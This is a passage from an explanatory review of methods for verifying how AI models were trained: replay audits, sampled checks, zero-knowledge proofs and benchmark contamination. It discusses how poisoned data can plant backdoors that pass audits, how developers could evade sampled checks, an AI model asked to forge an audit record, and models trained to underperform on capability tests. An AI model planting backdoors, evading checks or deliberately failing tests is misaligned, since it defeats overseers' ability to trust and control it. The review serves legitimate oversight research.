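In one run, Gensyn's 8-bit code for attention (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones) returned a gradient of exactly zero for some of the weights. Another part of the model grew to compensate, and from about 116 billion tokens the gradients rose slowly. If Gensyn had released that run with its code, every step could still have passed the audit, because the code would return the same wrong zero on every chip.

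The other fault came from the conversion to 8-bit integers, which restricts each weight to a small number of evenly spaced levels. The program learned this spacing during training, and it grew until it exceeded the range of the weights, so rounding error swamped them. After about 2,000 steps, the gradients in the first layers were more than a thousand times as large as they usually were in the finished run. The engineers found the cause by replacing one component at a time, then changed the program to recompute the spacing from the current weights at every step.

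The released run was much more stable. Its declared rule was to skip five steps whenever the gradient became too large, which happened twice. A replay confirms that the program applied this rule, but judging whether the rule helped requires looking at the loss curve.

### Are the evaluations verifiable too?

Donaghy and colleagues list evaluations among the things they released "in a verifiable manner." They published the evaluation code and the checkpoints, so anyone can rerun the tests and compare the scores. But they describe no hashes for the evaluations, and the audit program replays only training steps.

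Researchers can re-run a test without an auditable training run if the model's weights are public and the test procedure is fixed. For their comparison, Donaghy and colleagues downloaded OLMo 2 1B and tested it themselves. It scored 26.9 on MMLU, the same figure its developers had published, although OLMo 2 has no bitwise-reproducible training record.

The training record does help reveal whether a model trained on the test questions. Suppose Open-1B had scored 90% on GSM8K. Re-running the test would confirm the score. If every training step had also passed an audit, searching the published data could show whether the model had seen the answers.

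### Undisclosed data, biases and backdoors

Donaghy and colleagues say that users can now detect attacks that plant a backdoor with undisclosed data. This is true if the whole run is replayed. If Gensyn had added even a few extra documents to a batch, a replay with the declared batch would give different weights and the hash would not match.

The claim does not cover documents that Gensyn declared. The published collection contains 332 million of them, and one person reading a document a minute without sleep would need about 630 years to finish. About 80% of the text comes from the web. Gensyn mostly relied on the filters of the four public collections it combined, so someone could have published poisoned web pages that passed those filters without Gensyn noticing. Every replay would then train on those pages and reproduce the resulting backdoor exactly.

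Their statement about bias is also too strong. They concede that an audit does not remove biases, but they write that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present." An auditor can be certain which text the model learned from, but has to test the model to find out which biases it picked up, because that depends on how training combined hundreds of millions of documents. The record becomes more useful once a test has found a problem. If a strange phrase triggers a harmful answer, an investigator can search the data for documents containing it, find the training steps that used them, and train again from an earlier checkpoint without those documents to see whether the behaviour disappears.

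## ReplayAudit and Training Witnesses: auditing a sample of steps

Replaying a whole training run takes at least as much computation as the original training, so most auditors will check only a sample of the steps. Two systems from late 2026 are designed to do this. Xia and colleagues built ReplayAudit for fine-tuning, with an outside auditor replaying the steps. Liu and Sharma built Training Witnesses for pre-training, where a protected program on the developer's own computers replays some steps during the run. In both systems, the developer must commit to a step's result before learning whether anyone will check it.

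### Commit, seal, challenge, replay

ReplayAudit is for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights. Before training, the client and provider agree on the base model and settings, and the client commits to the dataset. The audit then has four stages:

1. At every step, the provider hashes a record of the batch, the training state before and after, and the reported loss, learning rate and size of the update. Each record includes the hash of the previous one, which fixes their order. Every few steps, the provider saves a complete checkpoint.
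2. After the last step, the provider seals the run by publishing hashes that fix the whole chain of records and the final weights.
3. The auditor waits for the next number from a public source of random numbers, combines it with the seal and uses the result to choose steps.
4. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, runs the training forward to that step and compares every state and reported value along the way with the record. They must match exactly.

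With a checkpoint every five steps, an audit of step 34 starts from the checkpoint at step 30 and replays four steps.

The order of the stages matters because a provider who knew the chosen steps in advance could perform only those steps honestly. The protection also fails if the provider can seal several versions of the run and submit the one whose challenge is easiest to pass.

The prototype that Xia and colleagues tested leaves out two parts of this design. It takes its random numbers from the local computer and records a hash of each batch without proving that the batch came from the client's dataset.

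### The odds of finding a bad step

Suppose a run has *N* steps, *k* of them are bad, and the auditor picks *s* steps at random. There are C(N, s) ways to pick them, and C(N − k, s) of these miss every bad step. The chance of picking at least one bad step is therefore

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

For a run of 200 steps with one bad step, ten checks miss it with probability 190/200, so the chance of finding it is 5%. With five bad steps, the chance of missing them all is

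(190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.772

and the chance of finding at least one is 22.8%.

| Bad steps among 200 | Chance that 10 checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance | Fine needed to deter cheating, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 | 19 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 | 1.45 |

The last column comes from a simple model of a provider who keeps the gain from cheating if the audit misses it and pays a fine otherwise. At a 5% chance of detection, the fine must be more than 19 times the gain (0.95 / 0.05) before cheating loses money on average. A small sample can therefore deter a commercial provider if someone can enforce a large fine, which Xia and colleagues did not test. A small sample is much less useful when a single bad step could do serious harm and the cheater doesn't care about the fine.

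Longer runs don't improve the odds of finding a single bad step. If auditors checked 1% of Open-1B's 80,957 steps, they would replay about 810 steps and still have only a 1% chance of picking the bad one.

Replaying whole intervals helps somewhat. If the bad step is the first after a checkpoint and checkpoints are five steps apart, the auditor will also replay it when checking any of the next four steps. In the 200-step example, this raises the chance of detection from 5% to 22.8%, the same as for five bad steps.

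The auditor can also make some steps more likely to be checked than others. ReplayAudit ranks steps by how much the reported loss changed and how large the update was, then makes about 80% of its checks among the top 15%. Xia and colleagues calculated the effect from three 200-step runs of a 7-billion-weight model, each with five steps at four times the agreed learning rate. The ranking put three of the five in the top group in every run, which raised the chance of picking at least one with ten checks to 64%. Skipped updates were harder to find. In two of three runs, none of them reached the top group and the chance fell to about 5%, far worse than choosing at random. A dishonest provider can also keep bad steps out of the top group by reporting smooth values for them.

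This ranking is the only use that ReplayAudit makes of the size of the loss, and a high rank doesn't make a step fail.

### Test runs on 7 to 14 billion weights

In a full test of the system, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five. They planted a false loss report at step 19, a false report of the update's size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The random challenge picked ten steps, including 35 and 51 but not 19. Seven steps passed. At step 35, the recorded update size was zero, but the replay gave about 0.085, so the verifier rejected the run and stopped. It had replayed 34 steps in about 145 seconds, while the training took 363 seconds.

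The verifier caught the other two faults in separate checks of steps 19 and 51, and it passed an honest step. The test shows that the parts work together, but one random challenge of one run can't establish a detection rate. Ten steps chosen uniformly at random would have had about a 27% chance of including at least one of the three faults.

The provider's misreporting of the size of the update at step 35 led to the rejection. The training at that step was correct, so that fault did not damage the model. A failed audit is good evidence that the record is false, but the client would still have to test the model to find out whether it is any worse.

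The exact comparison also worked on larger runs. In separate experiments on models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, all 2,100 replayed steps matched the originals bit for bit. These replays used the same type of chip and the same software as the training, which is much easier than reproducing training bit for bit across different hardware, as Open-1B aims to do.

It also adds less time to training. For the 7-billion-weight model, the recorded training took 13.4% longer than ordinary training on texts of 512 tokens and 49.9% longer on texts of 2,048. A smaller model with 1.5 billion weights took up to 78.6% longer. Almost all of the extra time went on making the chip's arithmetic repeatable, and the hashing and checkpoints added less than 1%.

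To check that repeatable arithmetic didn't harm the models, Xia and colleagues measured how often each one predicted the next token correctly on held-out text. The 7-billion-weight model scored 63.16% with or without repeatable arithmetic. The audit doesn't include this measurement.

### Poisoned data that the client declared

Xia and colleagues included harmful data that the client had committed to as a negative control, where the audit should find nothing. According to an appendix table, the audit detected 0% of these cases, however many steps used the poisoned data. When the provider used data outside the committed dataset, checking ten of the 200 steps detected 3.2% to 5.2% of cases with one bad step, about 22% with five and 40% to 42% with ten. These rates are close to the formula's predictions.

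All these figures come from a simulation that did not involve training a poisoned model. The program marked some of the 200 steps as violations, drew random samples and counted how often a sample included a marked step. For declared poison it marked no steps, so the result could only be 0%.

The simulation therefore adds no new evidence about poisoning, but it illustrates the real audit's rule that every step on the agreed data counts as correct. This makes *k* zero, as in the wrong-label run, so the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any sample, including all 200 steps.

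Xia and colleagues write that a passed audit shows only that the intervals the auditor checked match the provider's record. It does not show whether the rest of the run was correct, how much computation the provider paid for, or how good the final model is.

### OVIG: comparing gradients

ReplayAudit can require identical bits because the auditor uses matching hardware. Su and colleagues designed OVIG for verifiers with different chips. The provider still commits first and a random draw still picks the intervals, but the replay usually ends at slightly different weights from the recorded ones. The verifiers therefore compute gradients at both sets of weights on the same batch and check whether the difference is within limits from honest runs. Su and colleagues measured those limits on ten types of GPU and tripled them for safety.

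In the main test, OVIG increased computation by 14.3%, excluding the work of setting the limits. It relies on a committee with an honest majority and covers only deviations that show up in the gradients. Two equally bad sets of weights can give similar gradients, so a poor model can still pass.

### Training Witnesses: a record of every pre-training step

Models usually have too many weights to save a complete copy at every step of pre-training, so Liu and Sharma's system saves short summaries instead. They tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights.

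Before each step, a program running alongside training records a summary of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch. After the step, it records the new weights and optimizer state in the same way. It then derives a random number from these entries, and if the number is low enough, it checks the step by rerunning the declared training function from the old state. It compares the results with the recorded summary, the full optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. In the experiments, it checked 1% of steps.

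The program signs each entry and links it to the previous one. A verifier can then confirm that each step began where the last one ended and that the program ran every required check. The verifier doesn't replay any training and doesn't need to see the training method.

The summary of the weights, called a sketch, needs to be quick to compute but hard to cheat. The program combines the weights in each row of a matrix in several fixed, randomly chosen proportions. For example, suppose a row contains the weights 3 and 5, and the proportions are 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch is

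0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8

Changing only one of the weights changes the sketch, but changing both, to 7 and 2, leaves it at 5.8. Hiding a change therefore requires altering both weights by the right amounts. With *l* sets of proportions, a hidden change must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row.

The training function needs a size limit too, because a developer could hide a dataset inside the code. The program therefore measures the size of the compiled function and signs it before training.

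### What the two soundness bounds guarantee

Soundness limits the chance that a verifier accepts a false record. Liu and Sharma prove one bound for invalid training steps and another for final weights that don't belong to the record.

For a record with at least *k* invalid steps, the chance of acceptance is at most

ε^k

where ε is the highest chance that a single invalid step goes unnoticed. If every check of an invalid step were certain to catch it, a 1% check rate would give ε = 0.99. A record with 100 invalid steps would then pass with probability 37%, and one with 300 would pass with probability 5%.

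But the proven value of ε is much closer to 1, because it has to allow for an attacker who edits the weights directly, leaves the optimizer state alone and chooses changes that don't affect the sketch. Only the check of one random weight can then reveal the edit. For this case, the bound on a single step is roughly

ε = 1 − 0.01 × (fewest weights a hidden edit must change) / (weights in the model)

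Suppose a hidden edit must change at least 1,000 of 100 million weights. Then ε = 1 − 0.0000001, and even with 100,000 invalid steps, the theorem alone guarantees only about a 1% chance of detection.

In experiments, Liu and Sharma tried to edit a model with 100 million weights so that its output on chosen texts would change but the sketch would not. The sketch detected every edit they report. They conclude only that the system is secure against "trivial" attacks of this kind, and a more skilled attacker might succeed.

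The guarantee about the final weights is much stronger. If all the recorded steps are valid but the developer hands over weights that the recorded run didn't produce, the verifier will accept them only if the developer has broken the cryptography, for instance by finding two sets of weights with the same hash. Neither bound depends on the loss, so both would hold even if the loss rose at every step.

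### Trusting a program on the developer's computer

In ReplayAudit, the auditor sees the checkpoints and batches and replays the steps. Training Witnesses keeps most of this private, but the program that makes the checks runs on a computer the developer controls, so the verifier has to trust that the developer hasn't tampered with it.

Liu and Sharma hide the program's code and secret keys inside an obfuscated virtual machine, a small simulated computer meant to be hard to reverse-engineer. They assume the developer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code into another program or alter it without spoiling the record. A zero-knowledge proof of the checks could replace this assumption, but the fast version relies on it. Liu and Sharma also assume the developer gets only one attempt per run, since otherwise it could cheat repeatedly until the checks happened to miss every bad step.

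As a test, Liu and Sharma told Kimi K3, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to reverse-engineer the program and produce a false record that would pass. It failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence that a false record is hard to produce, because a developer with a strong motive could spend months on the problem and use better models. Liu and Sharma partly acknowledge this weakness, saying they did not carry out a full professional security audit.

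If the program works as intended, checking 1% of steps is nearly certain to detect text that the developer secretly substituted, added or removed, at all the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. Choi and colleagues' memorization test, from the 2023 work on Proof-of-Training-Data, could not reliably detect additions.

These attacks were spread evenly over the run, which gives the random checks many chances to find them. If a developer put all the undeclared text into one step, there would be only a 1% chance of that step being checked. If the text were spread over ten steps, the chance of at least one of them being checked would be 9.6%, and over 100 steps it would be 63%.

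On two H100 GPUs, Training Witnesses took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Open-1B's auditable run was 6.7 times slower than ordinary training, but it used arithmetic that gives the same result on many kinds of chip. Training Witnesses doesn't need such arithmetic because it makes its checks on the chips that do the training.

### Making a test score more credible

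A training record doesn't contain test scores, but it can make a score easier to believe by showing whether the test questions were in the training data, as in the example of Open-1B and GSM8K.

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, shows why this matters. It contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. The bug reports and original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in training data.

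OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the test. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact details of the problem. Google's model supplied the line numbers of the fix when given only a task's identifier.

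This kind of memory can help a model pass unfair tests. When engineers examined 138 problems that an older OpenAI model had often failed, they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests rejected correct fixes for not using a function name that the bug report never mentioned. A model that has seen the original fix may know the name. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

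Later studies estimated how much leaked problems raise models' scores. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues had people reveal each problem to a model a little at a time and look for details that it could only have remembered. They found clear signs of leakage for more than 65% of the problems in every model tested. When they renamed and rearranged the code without changing what it did, the models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same changes had no such effect on tasks written after the models' release, so they hadn't simply made the problems harder. *BenchChecker* (2026) instead removed the contaminated problems, which lowered the ten best systems' scores by up to 11.8% of their original value. The drop was more than 20% on problems that would take a person one to four hours.

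These methods can show that a model has seen a problem, but they can't prove that it hasn't, because a model may fail to repeat something it has learned. A complete training record could settle the question for each problem. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 problems, and the record shows that 100 of them were in its training data. If it solved 95 of those 100, it solved 305 of the other 400, and an auditor could report a score of 76% instead of 80%. Developers already do something similar without a record. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screens its results for signs of memorization and leaves the suspect problems out of its headline scores.

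Someone still has to run the test honestly. The public leaderboard that Liu and Sharma set up can store a model's evaluation results next to its training record but doesn't verify the scoring. The test also has to be sound. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and stopped models from looking up the fixes during the test. Its problems are still older than the models it tests, so a model could have memorized the answers in training.

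### Paraphrased test questions

Training Witnesses detects only exact copies of a test question. Its program slides a fixed-length window over the training text and computes a short hash of the tokens in the window at each position. A verifier computes the same hashes for a test question and looks for matches. With a window of three tokens and a simplified hash, tokens numbered 4, 1 and 7 might give 417 mod 97 = 29, while 4, 1 and 8 give 30. Replacing one token changes the hash of every window that contains it, so a paraphrase with a different word in every window would produce no genuine matches. A translation would almost certainly go undetected too.

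This gap is serious because reworded test questions are common in training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) looked for training items that teach a model how to solve a test problem without repeating its wording. They searched all of the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and a 1% sample of its pre-training data. They found such items for 76% of the problems in a competition programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter for removing test questions caught more than 6.5% of the reworded copies.

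The copies also raised scores on problems that had no copy. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. When these made up about 4 in every 10,000 training items, the rate they estimated for real training data, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Most of the gains in their experiments did not carry over to related tests. A check of each question would therefore miss part of the problem even if it could recognize paraphrases, because training on similar questions can make a question easier for the model even when that question is absent from the training data.

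Given the same evidence, the corrected score of 76% in the earlier example could still be too high, though it would be more credible than the original 80%. Removing the 100 problems with exact copies would still leave those with reworded copies, and practice on either kind of copy could have helped the model with the remaining problems.

If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, a record of the fine-tuning doesn't cover what that model learned earlier. Liu and Sharma give the verifier access to the starting weights and assume that it could spot hidden information in them, but inspecting weights doesn't reliably show whether a model has seen a test. To rule out even exact copies of the test in the training data, the records would have to go back to the random weights where the original model's training began.

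Publishing the data would make a much better search possible. Spiesberger and colleagues found the reworded copies by using one AI model to compare the meaning of the texts and another to judge the closest matches. They could do this because Olmo's developers had released their data. The hashes in a private record would not have been enough. But they had to rely on the developers' own account of what the model was trained on. For a model like Open-1B, with public data and a hash for every step, researchers could run the same search and also replay steps to check that the model was trained on the published data.

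## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and the 2026 plan for frontier models

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a developer prove mathematically that the declared procedure produced the weights from the data, while keeping both secret. The verifier does not need to see the data and checkpoints, which ReplayAudit requires, or trust a program on the developer's own computer, which Training Witnesses requires. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training itself, so for large language models researchers have only managed it for fine-tuning.

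### What the developer proves

Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, gave the idea a formal definition in 2023. A public learning algorithm *C* takes data *D* and random numbers *r*. The developer publishes a commitment to *D* and *r*, another to the weights *W*, and a proof that

W = C(D, r)

The verifier checks the proof against the two commitments and accepts or rejects it. It should almost never accept an incorrect model, meaning one whose weights differ from those that *C* produces from *D* and *r*. If the declared learning rate makes training diverge, the diverged weights are the correct ones, and the verifier should reject any others, even if they perform better.

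The verifier can also supply the random numbers, which stops the developer from choosing ones that plant a backdoor. *ZKBoost* (2026) uses the same relation for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so the definition isn't specific to neural networks.

Certifying held-out loss as well would take a second condition, with a test set *S* and a limit *v*:

W = C(D, r) and L(W, S) ≤ v

The developer would then also have to prove the computation that runs the finished model on *S*. In ZkAudit, a system that Allen and colleagues describe, the developer first proves the training, and auditors can later ask for any function of the committed data and weights, again with a proof. A loss test could be one of those functions. Liang and colleagues built a system that proves a model's loss without proving its training.

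### Why the proof uses whole numbers

A proof would be of little use if checking it took as much work as training. Freivalds' algorithm shows how a verifier can check a matrix multiplication with less work than repeating it. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the developer claims that their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks random numbers, say (2, 3). Multiplying *B* by them gives (28, 38), and multiplying *A* by that result gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by (2, 3) also gives (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the claimed product would have given (104, 239), and the mismatch would have revealed the error.

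For matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications instead of a billion. A false product can pass if the verifier picks random numbers that hide the error, but drawing them from a huge range makes that very unlikely.

Rounding breaks the method. A chip that keeps only two significant digits still gets the product in the example right, because every entry has two digits. But in the check, 4 × 38 = 152 becomes 150, so the last number is 84 + 150 = 234, which rounds to 230. Computing it the other way gives 86 + 150 = 236, which rounds to 240, so the verifier would reject a correct answer.

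Most proof systems therefore use exact whole-number arithmetic. The program multiplies every value by a fixed scale and drops any remaining fraction. With a scale of 100, 1.27 becomes 127 and 0.004 becomes 0. A GPU would not lose the 0.004, because it uses floating-point numbers, which keep the leading digits of even very small values. Real systems use much finer scales, but the proof still covers a slightly different computation from the one a GPU would normally run.

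Developers also replace functions whose computation is awkward to prove. Garg and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve of logistic regression with three straight lines. At an input of 0.5, the curve gives about 0.62 and the replacement gives 1.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* sets explicit limits on such errors and reports their effect on quality. Perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain, rose by 2% to 3% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. For a model as uncertain as Open-1B, that would mean a rise from about 13 to a little over 13.3. The certificate doesn't verify this small increase, because the system runs its validation tests outside the proof.

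### The cost so far

Garg and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no answer from a weighted sum. With 1,024 features and 262,144 records, training took about one second and the proof took about 70 minutes, not counting a preparatory phase they didn't time. Data checks took up most of the proof time, and a developer could reuse them when training another model.

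Later systems covered neural networks. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combined the proofs for different layers and training steps instead of handling them strictly in order. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, in which each new proof also confirms the one before, so the verifier only has to check the last.

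Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, reached 13 billion weights by proving LoRA fine-tuning. They later renamed their system VeriLoRA.

| System | Year | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | 2023 | Logistic regression | About 70 minutes for the run |
| Kaizen | 2024 | Network with 10 million weights | About 15 minutes per step |
| VeriLoRA | 2025 | LoRA on 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
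| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | 2025 | LoRA, model size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step |

These times come from different hardware and settings, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress. At Kaizen's speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B took would need 2.3 years, even for a network about 160 times smaller than Open-1B. VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the steps they cover, according to the review *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). Taotao Wang co-wrote both the review and the VeriLoRA paper. When Xia, Xu and Wang ran VeriLoRA on a 13-billion-weight model with texts of 2,048 tokens, one step took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has.

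Verifiable Fine-Tuning looks much faster, but without the model's size nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from a better method. Its most useful addition is a set of quotas on the data. Each text carries tags for its source, licence and subject, and the proof shows that in every epoch

number of texts used from a category ≤ quota for that category

In the experiments, the quotas allowed at most 600 medical texts and 900 financial texts per epoch. The proof counts tags without verifying that they are correct, so if the developer had tagged a medical text as general, it would not have counted towards the medical quota.

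### The plan for frontier pre-training

In 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reported an estimate that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a different design could keep the developer's extra cost to about 2% to 10%. The design saves work by proving only small random samples of the training run. Their worked example is Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights.

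Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a specification of one complete training step. The specification lists every operation, the rounding rules and the order in which the chips add numbers. The auditor sees only the specification's hash, so the model's design stays secret.

During training, the developer's computers hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, including the layer's input and output. These hashes could all be consistent even if the computation they represent never took place, so the plan also has the auditor attach a device, outside the developer's control, that hashes the messages passing through the network cables between the machines. The developer must use repeatable arithmetic, so re-running a step should produce the same messages.

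The auditor commits to a secret random seed in advance and reveals it once the developer has sealed the record. The seed determines which steps, layers and values to check. For each check, the developer re-runs the step from stored weights and proves that the chosen values follow from the committed ones. Each copy of the weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so the developer may keep only the most recent copies. In that case, the auditor has to challenge each stretch of the run before the developer deletes the weights from that stretch.

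This design also avoids the mismatch between whole numbers and floating-point numbers. A floating-point number consists of a sign, some digits and an exponent, all of which are whole numbers. To check 1.26 × 10² times 3.4 × 10⁻³ with three-digit rounding, a proof can confirm that 126 × 34 = 4,284, work out the exponent and confirm that 4.284 rounds to 4.28. The proof therefore covers the chip's own arithmetic, including the rounding.

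Proving a whole training step this way would take about 170 years on 1,024 GPUs, at the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. They propose checking 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product instead, which cuts the time to about seven hours. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

0.99^4605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰

If only one entry in a million is wrong, the same sample has less than a 0.5% chance of including a wrong one.

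The plan uses three types of proof. A genesis proof covers one step at the start, on examples the auditor picks, and ties the committed specification to what the hardware does. Step proofs answer the auditor's challenges during or after the run. Ex-ante attestations are promises the developer makes before training, such as a limit on computation, and the later proofs show whether the run keeps to them.

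### How strong the sampling is

Garg and colleagues' definition covers every training step, but this plan leaves most steps unproved. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad step would probably go undetected. With 1,000 checks in a run of 100,000 steps, the chance of checking the bad step is 1%, the same as in an ordinary replay audit. Using zero-knowledge proofs protects the developer's secrets but doesn't improve that chance.

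The cost estimate and the main detection figure are also based on different amounts of checking. The budget for checks is $326,000, about 0.33% of the cost of a $100 million training run. It pays for ten full steps and 10,600 smaller checks, most of them on a single operation. The detection figure is based on 1,000 sampled steps. If 1% of the steps were bad, that sample would miss them all only about 0.004% of the time. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that 500 to 1,000 random challenges would cost $7 million to $14 million in the worst case. A regulator who wanted the stronger guarantee might have to add 7% to 14% to the cost of the run.

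### What they measured and what they estimated

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown from repeatable arithmetic | 1.6% to 8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight Llama model with eight H100 GPUs |
| Slowdown from hashing | 0.5% to 1.5% | Estimated for an optimized program |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |
| Total for the developer at 405 billion weights | About 2% to 10% | Estimated from the items above |
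| Proof of one full step | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimated |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimated |

The slowdown is the only measured item, and it was measured on a model nearly 60 times smaller than the one in the worked example. It was 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% with texts of 8,192, so it could be higher for longer texts. It also depends heavily on the setup, and was close to 50% in ReplayAudit's tests of a model of similar size at 2,048 tokens.

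The measurement did not cover splitting a single matrix multiplication among the GPUs in one machine, which large runs often do. The repeatable ways of combining the results reduced communication speed by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that a custom program could avoid most of this loss, but they have not built one.

The paper lists thirteen open problems, although its title says that verification "is possible". Three concern the proofs, two concern repeatable computation, four concern the network device and other hardware witnesses, three concern extending the plan to other kinds of training, and one concerns building a tool to turn ordinary training code into a specification.

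The riskiest problem is proving backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, in floating-point arithmetic. Kaizen proved backpropagation for a model with 10 million weights, but in whole-number arithmetic. The first floating-point target is a language model with one million weights, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say they would have to redesign the protocol if this failed. Their title is therefore premature, because they argue in detail only that verification may be possible, and their 36-month estimate depends on solving a problem whose difficulty nobody knows yet.

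Hardware errors also make verification harder. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting it, and a run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 such errors. Just one could make an honest developer fail a check, and developers could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors.

### Limits enforced during a run

An ex-ante attestation on computation works like a meter. Each step proof carries a running total *F*:

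F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step *t*, with F(t) ≤ limit

The specification fixes the number of operations in each step, so a developer can accept a limit on total operations before training and prove that the run stays below it. Some AI laws and proposed agreements use such limits.

Cheating on the total is fairly easy to catch. The network device would detect extra steps, and a larger model would not match the committed specification. If the developer secretly trained on twice the declared data, half of the steps would use undeclared examples, and seven random checks would find at least one such step with probability 1 − 2⁻⁷, or 99.2%. The plan offers weaker results for most other kinds of cheating.

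The developer can also promise to train the model in a certain way, for example without reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. But that promise applies only to the run the auditor observes, so the developer could copy the final weights to another cluster and start reinforcement learning there.

For data filters, a public classifier examines a random sample of the committed texts inside the proof. Suppose it flags 0.5% of 10,000 texts. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample is likely to stray from the whole, then gives

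0.5% + √(ln 100 / 20,000) ≈ 2.0%

as an upper limit on the flagged share of the whole dataset, with 99% confidence. In a collection as large as Open-1B's, 2% is more than 6 million documents. The proof also inherits the classifier's mistakes, so harmful texts that the classifier fails to recognize would not count at all.

### Could a run have a capability limit?

The plan sets no limit on capability, and its verifier "never evaluates a held-out loss". An auditor can use the specification to calculate how much computation a training step takes, but not to predict the step at which a model will first be able to write a working cyber-exploit. The paper defines a stronger form of verification, in which a model passes only if its loss is close to the best achievable, but says that the protocol does not prove that a model meets this standard.

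To add a capability limit, the developer and auditor would have to agree on test tasks, prompts, tools, a scoring method and a maximum score. The developer would then have to run the committed weights on the tests at regular points during training and prove the scores. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving a benchmark score only once, after the run. Even with repeated tests, a model could exceed the capability limit between tests, whereas a run can be stopped before it exceeds a computation limit.

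Proving the test results may soon be practical. Xia and colleagues report in their review that an earlier system took about 0.39 seconds per token to prove the output of a model with 13 billion weights. The company Attestable has since reported about 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion weights.

Interpreting the scores would be harder, because a capability limit gives a developer who wants to continue training a reason to choose weak prompts or train the model to fail the test. The proof would confirm the resulting low score, but the model might do much better with another prompt or a little more training.

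### Training that the plan leaves out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed the protocol for pre-training dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The choice of experts depends on the data, so the specification can't list it in advance. The developer would therefore also have to commit to each choice during the run and prove that it was correct.

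Another gap arises when training is spread across several data centres, because the auditor may not be able to place a device on every link. Even within one data centre, the device can't monitor messages between GPUs in the same machine.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training is probably the most important omission. As with Proof-of-Training-Data, the difficulty is that the training examples don't exist beforehand, so a proof would have to cover how the model generated each answer and how the program calculated its reward. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where fixed rules can calculate the reward.

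The 2026 plan starts with dense pre-training on the grounds that it is the simplest case and that every later version of a model builds on it. The plan also describes dense pre-training as the largest single block of training computation, but notes that mixture-of-experts designs and reinforcement learning matter increasingly to what frontier models can do. Two developers could start from the same certified weights, and one could then use reinforcement learning to make its model much better at finding software vulnerabilities. The pre-training certificate would still be accurate for the weights both developers started from, but it would not show that the resulting models differ.

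An auditor could still tell from the hash that the weights had changed. A second proof could start from the certified weights and cover the later training. VeriLoRA and Verifiable Fine-Tuning show how this might work when the training examples exist in advance, but neither has been shown to work for reinforcement learning on examples the model generates during training.

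## zkLLMPoT: proving a model's loss without proving its training

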